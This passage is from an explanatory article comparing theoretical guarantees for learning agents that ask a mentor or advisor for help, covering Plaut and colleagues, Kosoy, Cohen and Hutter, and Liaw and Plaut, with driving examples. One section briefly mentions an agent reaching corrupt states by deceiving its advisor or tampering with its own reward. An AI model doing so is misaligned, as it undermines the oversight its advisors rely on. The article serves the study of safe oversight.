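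They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure distances between scenes perfectly. For example, it would have to measure a scene with a partly hidden stop arm as far from one with a parked bus. If the agent's representation places the two scenes close together, the agent will treat the stop arm as familiar and won't ask for help.

### Inheriting the mentor's disasters

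Both papers measure regret against the mentor, who may be far from optimal. Suppose the mentor's advice has a 2% chance of disaster on each rare request. Over 50 such requests, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. An agent that copies this mentor perfectly has the same chance of disaster, but its regret is zero.

For a learner to have a 99% chance of surviving 50 requests, the chance of disaster would have to be at most about 0.02% per request. By the rule of three, showing that an advisor is this safe would take about 15,000 rare cases without a disaster.

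In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether." A designer may not have to go that far, since limiting where the agent operates can keep it out of situations the mentor can't handle.

The theorems also assume that the mentor follows one fixed policy, so they don't cover a tired human, who may say "stop" in one scene and "proceed" in an almost identical one. If proceeding is dangerous in both, local generalization fails, because reusing the wrong answer adds a large risk even though the scenes barely differ. The agent records the mistake as evidence that proceeding is acceptable in similar scenes, so if its learned policy later recommends proceeding in one of them, it won't ask first.

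A mentor who wrongly says "proceed" in every such scene can satisfy the assumption, and the agent then incurs no regret for doing the same. The theorems therefore apply more readily to a consistently bad mentor than to a mostly good one who makes random mistakes. A designer could reduce the damage from random mistakes by storing a "proceed" only after two advisors have given it independently.

### An advisor who never enters a trap

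Kosoy compares the agent with the best possible policy instead of the advisor's. In *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent can hand over a step to the advisor, who acts in its place while the agent observes. Kosoy calls the advisor ε-*sane* if two conditions hold in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, which rules out entering a trap.
- The advisor has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

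Since ε can be small, a sane advisor may waste time in 99% of cases, as long as none of its mistakes is permanent.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behavior in it. It picks one at random, favoring the more probable ones, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor would sometimes take that action in the current state. If so, the action must be safe, because a sane advisor never does anything unsafe. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor. It drops hypotheses once they become very improbable.

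In this way the agent can surpass its advisor. If there are no traps, even an advisor who acts at random is sane. Always delegating to this advisor would earn a mediocre reward, but the agent can learn which action is best.

The agent's planning horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which it discounts each later step. Kosoy proves that regret grows no faster than H^(3/4) and the number of delegations no faster than about H^(1/4). For a horizon of a million steps, ignoring constants, these bounds are about 32,000 for regret and 32 for delegations.

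The worst-case limits also grow with the number of hypotheses N, roughly as N^1.5. With 100 hypotheses, both figures are 1,000 times larger, so the limit on regret exceeds a million and guarantees nothing at this horizon. The proof requires a finite number of states, whereas Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many.

The advisor is required never to act unsafely, and even one violation could do serious harm. Suppose driving past a stopped school bus injures a child once in 1,000 times, and the advisor passes one by mistake without hurting anyone. Every hypothesis on the agent's list describes a sane advisor, so the agent rejects all those in which passing the bus is unsafe. If passing saves time, the agent may now do it whenever it meets the same situation, which could make it more dangerous than an advisor that rarely makes this mistake.

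### Corrupt states and a weaker requirement

Kosoy's earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, also allows for *corrupt states*, in which neither the advisor nor the reward signal is still reliable. An agent might reach one by deceiving its advisor or tampering with its own reward, for example. The theorem holds even if the advice is bad inside a corrupt state, as long as the advisor never leads the agent into one.

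Kosoy writes in the post that this requirement is "still unrealistic for humans in the real world." The requirement assumes an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe, so the theory couldn't describe an AI system that prevents catastrophes its advisor can't.

She then weakened the requirement in a follow-up by separating dangerous states, where a catastrophe is impending, from safe ones. The advisor must still be sane in safe states, but in dangerous states each step may have a small probability δ of permanent loss.

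In her example, only one of 2ⁿ plans prevents the catastrophe. The advisor writes plans at random but can recognize the right one with some probability once it is complete. With n = 40 and δ = 1/n⁵, there are about a trillion plans and the catastrophe comes after about 100 million steps on average, so the advisor working alone will almost certainly fail. The agent has only a short list of hypotheses about which plan is right, and it can use the advisor's reactions to choose among them.

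As n grows, the agent's chance of catastrophe approaches 0 and the advisor's approaches 1. But the upper bound on the agent's risk falls slowly, as 1/n^(1/4). Ignoring constants, it is still about 40% at n = 40.

This version suits an advisor who can recognize a good plan but can't produce one. It helps less when the advisor has poor judgment in rare emergencies, because the longer it takes to reach safety, the smaller δ has to be. If δ is 2% and safety is 50 steps away, even the best policy fails about 64% of the time.

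### Whether a sane advisor could exist

In an online discussion of Kosoy's work, a commenter asked why anyone should assume that such an advisor exists. To know which actions are catastrophic, the advisor might have to understand much of the agent's reasoning, including its picture of the world.

Kosoy agreed that a person may act sanely when left alone but not when taking over from an AI system halfway through a plan, because the reasons for the plan are hidden inside the system. She proposed that the advisor keep a diary explaining their reasoning. An agent that does only what its advisor might do would then have to keep the diary too, and the advisor could read it before taking over.

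The commenter replied with the example of an AI system building a nuclear reactor while its advisor doesn't understand reactors. Writing the plan in the diary would help, but the commenter considered this the same as requiring the system to be transparent. Kosoy answered that transparency would follow from the theory without a separate technique, because the advisor wouldn't build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of reactors, so the agent wouldn't either.

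The commenter's objection is strong because the definition requires sanity in every state, including those the advisor would never have reached alone. The teacher model described earlier had the same difficulty and often failed when it had to continue from a student's mistakes. A diary could supply missing context, but it wouldn't help someone who reads the full explanation and still overlooks a partly hidden stop arm.

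Kosoy also suggested judging sanity by the advisor's own beliefs about the environment. Many more people would count as sane, since few would knowingly enter a trap. The agent would do as well as possible according to the advisor's beliefs, but the guarantee would not cover any danger the advisor doesn't know about.

### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent itself more cautious. Their agent assigns a probability to each of many world-models, which are possible descriptions of how its environment works. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

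Suppose a car has three world-models, and values run from 0 to 1:

| World-model | Probability | Value of passing the bus | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 8% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 2% | 0 | 0.6 |

The average value of passing is 0.87, so an ordinary agent would pass. An agent with β = 0.95 would also pass, because A and B cover 98% of the probability and the worst value of passing under either is 0.8. An agent with β = 0.99 has to include C as well, which lowers the worst-case value of passing to 0, so it waits.

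The agent asks its mentor whenever the worst-case value of every available policy is 0. It may also ask when the mentor might do much better than its own cautious choice. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks the mentor when the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If the car with β = 0.99 is sure that its mentor would pass the bus, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, it asks about 14% of the time.

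This rule can leave the riskiest choices to the mentor. The car would have waited if left alone, but it asks for help because the mentor might be bolder, and the mentor then acts in its place. If C is the true model, asking for help causes the disaster.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability that it asks the mentor for help falls to zero. Their main safety result is that, for any given event that has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. This holds even if the agent's designers never thought of the event, as long as it is simple enough for the agent's world-models to represent.

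The proof uses a world-model that matches the real world until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever after. No observation before the event can distinguish this model from the truth. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps it in its set of world-models, and the worst-case value of causing the event is 0.

The chance that this protection fails is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true world-model, and c is the initial probability of the doom-predicting model divided by w. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires β = 0.9999999. An agent this pessimistic would probably need its mentor for almost everything at first. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period in which the mentor makes all the decisions could raise w considerably.

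The guarantee doesn't cover events that the mentor causes. If the mentor drives past a stopped school bus and nothing bad follows, this refutes the model that predicted disaster, and the agent may later pass stopped buses itself. A narrower event, such as passing a stopped bus while a child is crossing, would still be unprecedented, so the agent would avoid it.

The agent may also do something far more often than its mentor did. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time. This improves on the mentor, but the same tendency is dangerous when the mentor took the seemingly more rewarding action by mistake.

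The performance guarantee is limited because it compares the agent with the mentor only from the agent's current position. If a mentor's mistake has put the agent in a trap, matching the mentor from there is easy. The theorem also doesn't bound how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level, and the full calculation is intractable except with very simple sets of models.

Later work applies similar ideas to imitation. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) shows that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, if the environment doesn't treat the two differently. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses a pessimistic imitator to restrain a reward-seeking agent. An ordinary imitator rules out only actions that the demonstrator clearly would never take, so the agent can exploit the uncertain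 cases. A pessimistic imitator rules those out too. With either imitator, the agent's risk still depends on the demonstrator's, including in rare situations.

### Replacing the advisor with a harmless action

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent with no advisor. The agent can abstain, which always earns 0, or follow an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Liaw and Plaut assume that the policy does well in the most familiar situation and that its reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar. The agent tries the policy only in a trusted region around the most familiar situation, and stops using it wherever it finds that the policy does harm.

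Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution of this kind is necessary. An agent that tries the policy on its first step regardless of the situation can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no agent can find out whether the policy works, because trying it is too dangerous and abstaining provides no information.

With this approach, safety depends on the fallback action instead of the advisor, so the fallback must be harmless even in rare situations. Stopping isn't always harmless, as the blocked ambulance in Austin shows.

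### How the guarantees compare

| Work | Main assumptions about the advisor | Guarantee | If the advisor is unsafe in the help region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues (2024) | Follows a fixed, learnable policy whose answers carry over to similar situations | The agent survives nearly as often as the mentor and asks less and less | The agent can share the mentor's disasters and still have zero regret |
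| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | The same | The agent also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor | The same, and the lost reward doesn't count as regret |
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | Nearly optimal reward with few requests | One unsafe action can convince the agent that the action is safe |
| Kosoy's weaker version | Sane in safe states, with a small risk per step in dangerous ones | Nearly optimal reward if that risk is small enough | If the risk per step is too high, even the best policy is likely to fail |
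| Cohen and Hutter | The mentor's policy is among those the agent considers possible | The agent eventually matches the mentor and is probably never the first to cause a given event | The mentor can cause a disaster when asked, or set a precedent for one |
| Liaw and Plaut | No advisor, but abstaining must be harmless | Average regret falls to zero if the mix of situations stays the same | Not applicable, but the guarantee fails if abstaining does harm |
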